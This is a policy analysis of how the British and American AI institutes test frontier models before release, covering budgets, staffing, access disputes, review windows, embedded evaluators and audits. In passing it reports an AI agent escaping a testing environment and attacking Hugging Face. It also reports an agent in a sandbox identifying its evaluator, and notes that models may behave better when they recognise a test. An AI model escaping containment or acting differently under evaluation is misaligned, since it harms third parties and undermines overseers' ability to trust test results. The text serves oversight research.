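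Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. IFP's figure of $15 million adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI's funding would have fallen in October 2026 unless new money replaced it.

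Published comparisons disagree because they count CAISI's budget differently. AP counts only the yearly $10 million and puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer also counts the loan and puts it at almost six times.

CAISI's headcount is harder to determine because NIST's budget documents don't separate it from the rest of the agency's AI staff. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people at most, and fewer after paying for computing and contracts.

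### Whether the money has bought more tests

If a lack of staff were the main limit, UK AISI should have tested many more models as it grew. It had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024, and DSIT put the number at over 100 by March 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the number of tests grew as much, because the institute has published only a running total of models tested, without a yearly breakdown. There are two documented pre-release tests from 2024, one from 2025 and three from 2026, but these counts reflect disclosure as much as testing.

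The extra staff may have worked on bigger tests, since newer models need larger token budgets and better safeguards take experts longer to break. An institute may have to grow just to keep testing the same number of models.

Comparing countries gives slightly more evidence. UK AISI has roughly six to nine times as much money as CAISI, but nothing in the public record suggests that it tests six times as many models. Even if CAISI runs two evaluations per model, it tests about 12 models a year, compared with at least 15 for UK AISI. In 2026, CAISI has only one fewer documented pre-release test than UK AISI.

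So the larger budget seems to have paid for deeper testing and research more than for testing more models. This fits with Transformer's report that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. The comparison is rough, since both testing rates are averages over several years and the budgets are recent.

### Why a cost per model misleads

Dividing an institute's funding by the number of tests it runs is an unreliable way to estimate the cost of a test. For the British institute, £66 million divided by its minimum rate of 15 models a year gives about £4.4 million per test. For CAISI, $15 million divided by 24 evaluations gives about $0.6 million. Taken literally, these figures would make a British test about nine times as expensive as an American one.

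The British budget also pays for open-source software, advice to ministers, and research in seven areas, including alignment and how AI can influence people's views. The institute has over £15 million in grants to give to outside researchers, though it doesn't say over how many years. It would have all these expenses even if it tested no models.

The institute's £66 million budget may also leave out part of the computing behind a test, because the institute lists its access to public supercomputers separately. The £1.5 billion figure given for those computers covers the whole programme, and the institute uses only a share of it.

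The cost of one more test is a better guide to what extra money could do. Suppose a test takes an eight-person team three weeks and each person costs $350,000 a year. At 46 working weeks a year, labour comes to about $183,000. Tokens for the larger run of hacking challenges described earlier might add as much as $180,000. The total is therefore roughly $0.2 million to $0.4 million, less than a tenth of the British average.

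The team size is a guess, and the estimate assumes that the tests already exist and the institute has access to the model. It also applies only up to a certain number of tests, after which the institute would have to hire another team and employ it all year. But it suggests that if UK AISI misses a major model, the reason is unlikely to be a lack of money for individual tests, and more plausibly a shortage of the right people.

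### From a budget to a working team

NIST has published its own estimate of what more money would deliver. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. A June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gives $28 million, but the formal request is the better source. The request forecasts how many reports on tests of frontier models the agency would publish each year:

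| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 a year |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 a year |

With nearly two and a half times the budget, CAISI would thus publish twice as many reports in the first year, and in later years the increase would be roughly proportional to the budget. This forecast is the closest thing to an official estimate of how much testing more money would buy, but it counts published reports, and CAISI can test a model without publishing anything. If the June 2026 halt in publishing continued, the centre could miss the forecast however many models it tested.

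The forecast starts slowly partly because hiring takes time. NIST assumes it will lose a quarter of the new staff's working time to vacancies in the first year, so the 34 posts provide the equivalent of 25 full-time people. Only five of the posts are for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in cyber offence. The rest include researchers and engineers who may help with tests, as well as programme managers, administrators and IT staff.

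Even after Congress provides money, it can take a year or more to increase an agency's capacity. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only about $38 million. It had 81 authorised posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and the agency planned to catch up in 2026, so they don't prove that CAISI had money it couldn't use.

NIST budgeted pay of $143,913 or $169,279 a year for each of the new scientific and technical posts. IFP's model uses $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington, as the midpoint for technical staff. IFP argues that CAISI would have to use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more than that and compete with industry. CAISI and UK AISI have still hired people from leading companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and Paul Christiano,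 CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. Low pay probably makes it harder to hire many such people than to hire a few.

**Specialists and clearances.** Tests for biological weapons risks need specialists as well as good software engineers. IFP expects CAISI to develop these tests with other departments that already have those specialists. Some of the work is also classified, so new employees with the right skills may still have to wait for a security clearance before they can do it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

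Obernolte proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew the proposal because he didn't know the right number. NIST tells prospective staff that the centre can also bring in guest researchers and work with non-profit groups. IFP also mentions temporary transfers from universities and other agencies, but calls such measures too piecemeal to support even a basic CAISI.

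Authorised posts may also stay empty. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its officials told government auditors they were unlikely to hire while their office was being reorganised. CAISI does different work but has faced similar uncertainty, with a new name, closer ties to the White House and proposals to move it out of NIST.

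CAISI lost two directors in about three months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House had him removed four days into the job, according to Transformer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from the department, which thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

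His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The director of NIST took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in early November. AP also reports other departures but doesn't say how many.

This can't have made recruitment easier, especially among people who have worked at Anthropic. Its effect on testing is less clear. Two sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was continuing its tests and research. UK AISI also kept testing models under Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025. Having an interim leader may therefore matter less than how CAISI lost its permanent ones.

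No statute establishes CAISI or sets out its duties. A commerce secretary could rename it and change its mission without a vote in Congress, and a later one could shrink or abolish it. A statute wouldn't directly increase testing, but it could help CAISI recruit people from secure jobs elsewhere by making its own jobs look safer.

### What Congress has decided

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill to give CAISI a statutory basis, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending but doesn't provide the money, so the centre would still depend on yearly appropriations.

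Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew "exactly how much money is required to allow CAISI to do its job". According to Transformer, a House rule also capped the amount at $20 million. The bill would therefore authorise twice what Congress appropriated for 2026 but $7 million less than the President requested for 2027.

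Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with this money CAISI could do much the same work as it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and gain more powers.

A broader AI bill that Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give CAISI the $100 million each year from 2027 to 2029. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the bill, which dates from the summer, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

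Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes an agreement before then less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. This is probably the same bill. If so, Trahan and Obernolte hadn't settled on a text by early December, and the $100 million was still a proposal.

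The ordinary budget process may matter more in the short run. In June the House's draft budget gave NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, down from $844 million in 2026, and the Senate had not yet agreed on a figure. IFP suggests that NIST could shift some of its other money to CAISI, but under that draft the centre would compete for money with laboratories that were already losing funds.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make staffing more urgent. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Any shortage of testers would therefore lead to models being released before their review was finished. The extra testers would have to work for the NSA or be lent to it.

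### What twice as many testers could do

UK AISI tests at least 15 models a year, so doubling its testing staff could add about 15 more if each test stayed the same size. If the institute lost a quarter of the new staff's time to vacancies in the first year, as NIST expects to, it could add about 11 that year. Training would lower that further, as would larger tests.

Doubling CAISI's staff might add as many as 24 evaluations a year. That could cover 24 more models if each needs one evaluation, or 12 if each needs two. Doubling the budget would add fewer evaluations unless the centre spent the same share of the new money on testing as it does of its current budget.

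If each test takes three team-weeks, two teams could complete just under three of the nine tests in a busy month like September, and four teams could complete just under six. If each test had to stay with one team, two teams could complete two tests and four teams could complete four. Doubling the staff would let them test two or three more models before launch, but at least three would still go untested.

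These sums assume that the institute receives every model in time. Of the 19 launches in the 2026 table, UK AISI probably tested between 7 and 11 before release, leaving 8 to 12 untested. It had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and developers reportedly withheld both of the 22 September launches from it. More staff could therefore have tested at most 5 to 9 more launches, and only if all of those went untested for lack of time.

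The real gain would almost certainly be smaller, since the institute may have skipped some weaker models on purpose and received others too late. It seems reasonable to guess that the institute would test two to five more launches a year, mostly in crowded months, which would raise the coverage rate by 11 to 26 percentage points. The new staff would have plenty of time left for deeper tests and the updates the table leaves out, but they still couldn't test a model that a developer didn't send.

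## Limits set by access, law and release timing

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026, but it never received Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. Both were among the year's biggest launches, and the institute had the same budget and staff for each. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world, but its funding did not secure access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

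The gap may be structural because the developer decides whether to share a model, when to hand it over and when to release it. The institute decides only how to use the time between handover and release. A bigger budget lets the institute do more in that time but can't extend it. Developers also have a reason to keep that time short, because they are competing with one another and with increasingly capable Chinese open models, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* points out.

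UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Asked in July 2025 about giving it statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). That means regulating organisations such as hospitals or banks when they use AI, which is normally after the model's release.

A well-funded institute can miss a model, but this evidence doesn't show how often that happens. The public record for 2026 has one confirmed and two reported cases of a developer withholding a model from UK AISI before launch. Developers have also shared important models when no law required it.

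### Where voluntary access worked

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI dates its first evaluation of the model to 13 April 2026, the week after Anthropic announced it. On 15 April, ministers used the findings in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), warning that AI models could now do hacking work that had required rare expertise.

On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among the very few organisations that had seen Mythos and Fable before release, and that this access had helped identify risks in advance (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*). Transformer reported in July that Anthropic's system card for the two models and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

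The table of 2026 launches marks both of these launches as "unknown", but developers normally publish a system card with the model, so the British tests reported in the cards probably took place before release. Counting both as tested would raise the lower bound on UK AISI's coverage from 3 of 19 launches to 5, or 26%.

Google has shared models too. The parliamentary question that Narayan declined to answer in January 2026 assumed that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before deployment.

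Developers benefit from giving expert testers access to their models, because the testers find holes in their safeguards before criminals do. This gives developers a reason to keep providing access even when no law requires it. But they can stop at any time, and their own government can ask them to stop.

### The British access dispute of September and October 2026

In June, the US Commerce Department imposed temporary export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a letter from the commerce secretary. The controls essentially banned foreign users from both models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was needed, S&P Global (2026) reported.

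Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had access. When ITPro asked, the Cabinet Office didn't deny this, but said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That reason restates the restriction without explaining it. De Zoete added that UK AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

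On 24 September, two days after OpenAI and Anthropic released more models, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, *Politico* cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted time to secure American systems first.

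A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. That makes the request fairly well established, although everyone who described it was anonymous. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

It is less clear whether the same request explains Mythos 5.1. Mint treats Anthropic's decision as compliance with the request, and the senior official said that reviewing models first had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI received Astra in the same week that it was not given Mythos 5.1. Either US agencies had already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy was newer or less strict than the official implied.

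The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

The next day, Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" (NDTV Profit). By saying "retain", he avoided conceding that Britain had lost any access. The only model he named was Google's, and *Politico*'s report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't show that those two companies had resumed sharing.

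OpenAI provided better evidence in November, when it said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no comparable statement about Anthropic's launch that month.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* stories. It may have been longer. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, and neither government has said whether or when the withheld models arrived.

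A South Korean official told MLex that American moves to control the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among leading national institutes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, discusses such moves as "securitisation", in which officials treat an issue as an existential threat and a smaller group decides what to do, with less disclosure than usual. That description fits this dispute, in which the public learned of the main decision and its reversal from newspapers.

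Diplomacy seems to have ended it. The *Telegraph* credited lobbying by Narayan, who himself credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The American order of June 2026

The American review process comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

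Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

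The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Press accounts often miss this. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), for example, describes the period as 30 days before public release.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before its partners receive it and still be within the order's terms. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so the order need not cover a model that is ordinary at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

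The order includes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This prevents agencies from using the order to create one, but Congress could still pass a law that requires testing. The clause also did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic later that month.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that developers who stay out of the voluntary framework may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. They also think the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports industry concern that a voluntary system will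 later become mandatory.

### The August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, and a White House official said they finished on time. The official gave no details of how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

The companies hadn't seen the details either before officials briefed them on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. It also pointed out that if the text stayed private, a company outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme it hadn't read.

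The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. TechCentral.ie attributes this to Axios and suggests that open models are exempt to help American companies compete with China. If the report is right, the exemption applies to the models for which early testing matters most.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, criticised the approach on different grounds. He said the United States still had no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models, and that a voluntary framework for closed models concentrated the uncertainty on a few companies.

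The White House had not published the text by 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and it is unclear whether the text has been published since. The evidence for the restriction to closed models therefore still comes from press reports.

### Whether 30 days is enough

Thirty days is enough for a light or standard test, since UK AISI's published estimates for both are two weeks or less. That may be too short if an early result is worrying and the testers need to look more closely.

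If a light test takes two weeks, including checking and reporting, and the experts then need three more weeks, the work takes 35 days. That is five days more than the order allows, and it leaves the developer no time to fix anything. The May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days, according to BGR, which would have left up to 55 days for fixes and retesting. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, which would have been enough only for the light test.

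More testers working in parallel could shorten some of this, so the five missing days are partly due to limited resources. But an AI agent has to work through a long task in sequence, and a study of how much a model helps human volunteers takes as long as the volunteers need.

The testing period could be longer in practice, because the government can keep testing while the trusted partners use the model. If the partners get the model two weeks before the public, the government could have up to 44 days before public release. It would learn more, but some outsiders would already have the model before testing finished.

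For Britain, the partner stage may matter more than the 30 days. If the United States insists on reviewing each model before any partner sees it, UK AISI would have only the time between the end of that review and the public launch. Two weeks would be enough for a standard test. If the developer launched the model as soon as the review ended, UK AISI would have no time to test it before release, even if every official in both countries wanted it to.

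### How the GPT-5.6 release moved

Release dates aren't fixed, however. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, an unnamed source told Axios. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the first release of GPT-5.6 would be limited and that he hoped for a wider one a "couple of weeks later", *The Information* reported. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, which fits that plan.

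Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The intervention required no new law. A delay of around two weeks is as long as a standard test.

It is harder to judge how freely OpenAI agreed. Anthropic had just withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive from the Commerce Department, so OpenAI knew what the government could do. The source said that OpenAI had been working with officials since before then, and denied that the administration was suddenly intervening more forcefully. Altman wrote that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model".

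This case weakens the claim that companies release models too quickly for governments to test them in time. A government can get more time if it has enough influence over the company and cares enough about the model. The American government has that influence over OpenAI. Britain, which is home to no major AI developer, has much less, and neither country could expect a company in China to give it the same extra time.

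### What a single test misses

Even an institute that received every model on time might not know what the public would be using six months later, because developers keep changing their models, sometimes without changing the name. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview between UK AISI's April and May tests.

The version released on launch day can also differ from the one tested, as OpenAI said of GPT-6.2 Astra. The tighter safeguards on the public version should make it safer, but UK AISI can't tell from its test how much safer. If a developer loosened a filter between the test and the launch, the results would make the model look safer than it is. An institute can reduce this risk by asking for a checkpoint that represents the launch version, as both institutes received for GPT-5.5, but it still relies on the developer to disclose any later changes.

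Models can also do harm before their developer has set a launch date. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A government test in the last month before launch would come too late to prevent an incident like this. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The government would learn from these reports what had gone wrong, but they don't give testers access to a model before the company starts using it.

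Open-weight models from developers without an agreement are the hardest to test before release, because the institutes usually get them on the same day as everyone else. But open models trail closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, so a dangerous result in an earlier test of a closed model gives governments some warning of what an open one may soon be able to do.

### What would lift each limit

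MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, called for a dedicated British regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm. The government hasn't adopted the idea. Asked in October 2025 about making pre-release testing mandatory, Narayan described UK AISI's voluntary work with developers.

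| Limit | What could lift it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer chooses not to share a model | Law | Proposed in Britain; the American order creates no such power |
| Washington holds an American model back from Britain | Diplomacy | Reportedly resolved in October, with no public guarantee |
| The model arrives too late for a deep test | A longer window | Up to 30 days in the American order, down from 90 in the draft |
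| The developer changes the model after the test | Law, or stricter terms in the agreements | Institutes can retest, if the developer tells them and gives them access |
| The company uses a model internally before any test | Law | The American task force wants reports of incidents |
| A foreign developer with no agreement publishes a model's weights | Nothing yet proposed | The American framework reportedly exempts open models |

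The EU's legal powers over developers don't belong in the last row, because they apply mainly to models already on the European market and because a recall can't reach copies people have downloaded.

Some of these remedies depend on one another. A British law that compelled access might have made Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1, but the company could then have faced a British demand for the model and a US request to wait. Anthropic could have avoided the conflict by not offering the model in Britain. The law would therefore work best alongside an agreement with Washington. It would also need a minimum access window, or a developer could comply by sending the model the night before launch.

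## Ways to test more of what is released

A law guaranteeing a month of access would help only if the institute had enough testers for a month like September 2026. The institute can come closer to handling such a month by making each test smaller or finding more testers. Governments and developers can also change how many models come out, and when.

### Testing only what changed

When a developer updates a model that an institute has already tested, the institute's staff can rerun a small set of tests and look closely only at the results that changed. UK AISI did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

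The hard part is deciding when a full test is due again. Illinois already draws a similar line for disclosure. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), a developer must publish a report no later than the launch of any "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An institute would need something more exact. It could run a full test if any of these is true:

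- The developer trained a new base model.
- The model's score on Epoch's index has risen more than three points since the last full test.
- The developer changed the safeguards or gave the model new tools.
- A year has passed.

Measuring gains from the last full test matters more than setting the limit at three points. Suppose a developer releases four updates after a full test, each scoring two points above the one before. If testers compare each update only with its predecessor, none exceeds the limit, even though the fourth scores eight points above the last fully tested model, a bigger gain than the one from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. If they compare each update with the last fully tested model, the second already exceeds the limit, with a gain of four points.

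A single update can also increase risk without being noticed. Its cyber skills may jump while its general score barely moves, or the developer may let users use far more tokens on a task without changing the model. So even the reduced test needs some tasks from every dangerous domain, including those the release notes don't mention. An institute can check whether this method works by fully testing a few updates chosen at random. If a full test finds much more than the small tests suggested, the method is failing.

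### Automated runs and short screening tests

Automation reduces the labour of running and grading tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use UK AISI's Inspect software. But people still have to check the scores. When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its standard software tasks in June, the measurement depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated some of the results (METR (2026)).

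A model may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who its human operator was. A model that recognises a government test might behave better than it would for a customer, and an automated test in a familiar environment contains the same clues every time. The main danger is a plausible but wrong score that nobody checks. Frequent disagreement between the automatic grader and people who read a sample of the transcripts is one warning sign.

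Screening saves time by giving every model a short test and running the full test only on those that exceed a set result, as UK AISI does with its tiers. It saves the most time when few models exceed that result, but a short test can easily miss a rare success. GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's network attacks in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true chance of success was 20%, a screen with two attempts would miss it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and even ten attempts would miss it about 11% of the time. Low token limits would make a miss more likely.

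The threshold for a full test should therefore be well below the result that would cause alarm. For a 32-step attack, the threshold could be a number of completed steps, since a model that reaches step 20 warrants longer testing even if it never finishes. The screen has failed if a model passes it and then does something, in a full test or in public use, that should have triggered closer testing.

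### Dividing the work between institutes

Two institutes could divide the test domains between them and accept each other's results. They already do some of this. For GPT-5.5, only their cyber tests overlapped, and a formal split would have avoided that overlap.

Under mutual recognition, the two countries would promise to accept each other's test results, which goes further than the joint testing they agreed on in 2024. Their institutes would have to agree on token limits and checkpoints, and share enough detail to trust each other's scores. Sharing that detail is difficult when some of the work is classified.

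Each institute would also depend on the other's access. If CAISI had left all cyber testing to UK AISI, it would have had no cyber results for Claude Mythos 5.1. If an institute repeated its partner's tests before acting on the results, that would be a sign that the arrangement isn't working, because it would no longer save work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. One of those organisations, Apollo Research, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which points out that tests of the final checkpoint come too late to catch something like the Hugging Face attack. Some risks also depend on a company's own controls, such as whether it monitors every use of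 a model.

Anthropic has so far gone further, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees can't see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less access and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing one chapter of an August risk report.

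OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December.

Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism seems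 fair, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but gives OpenAI credit for starting voluntarily.

The main weakness is that the company being examined chooses the evaluators and controls what they see. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Refused requests and heavy redactions would be signs of trouble, and outsiders should be able to see at least some of them because Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

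Most embedded work isn't tied to a particular release. METR, for example, will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. That could reveal a problem months before a release, but it wouldn't raise the coverage rate unless an institute accepted the result in place of its own test.

Private testers can also finish their work before a launch. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and published its evaluation on 26 June, 13 days before the public release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. An institute that wants to rely on such a test should ask for the unedited version.

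It isn't clear how many testers this would add. METR already works with both companies. The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also divide a small pool of specialists. If the evaluators hire from the institutes, the total number of testers may hardly grow.

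Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice UK AISI's yearly budget. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, while non-profits would use their own funds (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

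### Private audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ FLOP, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)), so an auditor could approve a company without testing any of its models.

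The Illinois disclosure rule could make the count more complete. It requires large developers to summarise, in the report that accompanies each new model, how far third-party evaluators were involved. If developers named the institutes there, many of the "unknown" marks in the 2026 table would become "tested" or "not tested". The known coverage rate could then change even if the institutes did no more testing.

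Neither California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, nor New York's requires audits. In July 2026, Illinois was the only one of the three states that required them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to have controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring work, which need not involve testing each model before release. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support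 its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help private testing firms become trusted providers, with the national accreditation service certifying them. Their proposal is mainly for buyers in areas such as critical infrastructure, but an institute could also use the certification to hand routine tests to private firms and keep the hardest ones for itself. The firms would still need developers to give them access.

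Audits could also become a formality, because developers choose and pay the auditors. A run of clean reports followed by a serious incident would suggest that this had happened.

| Remedy | When it acts | Who pays | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | During development and after release | Anthropic pays Accenture; non-profits would use their own funds | METR has had access since October; SecureBio has published a pilot review |
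| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | During training and internal use | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing | Agreements announced; reports still to come |
| Illinois audit | Once a year | The developer | Starts in 2028 |
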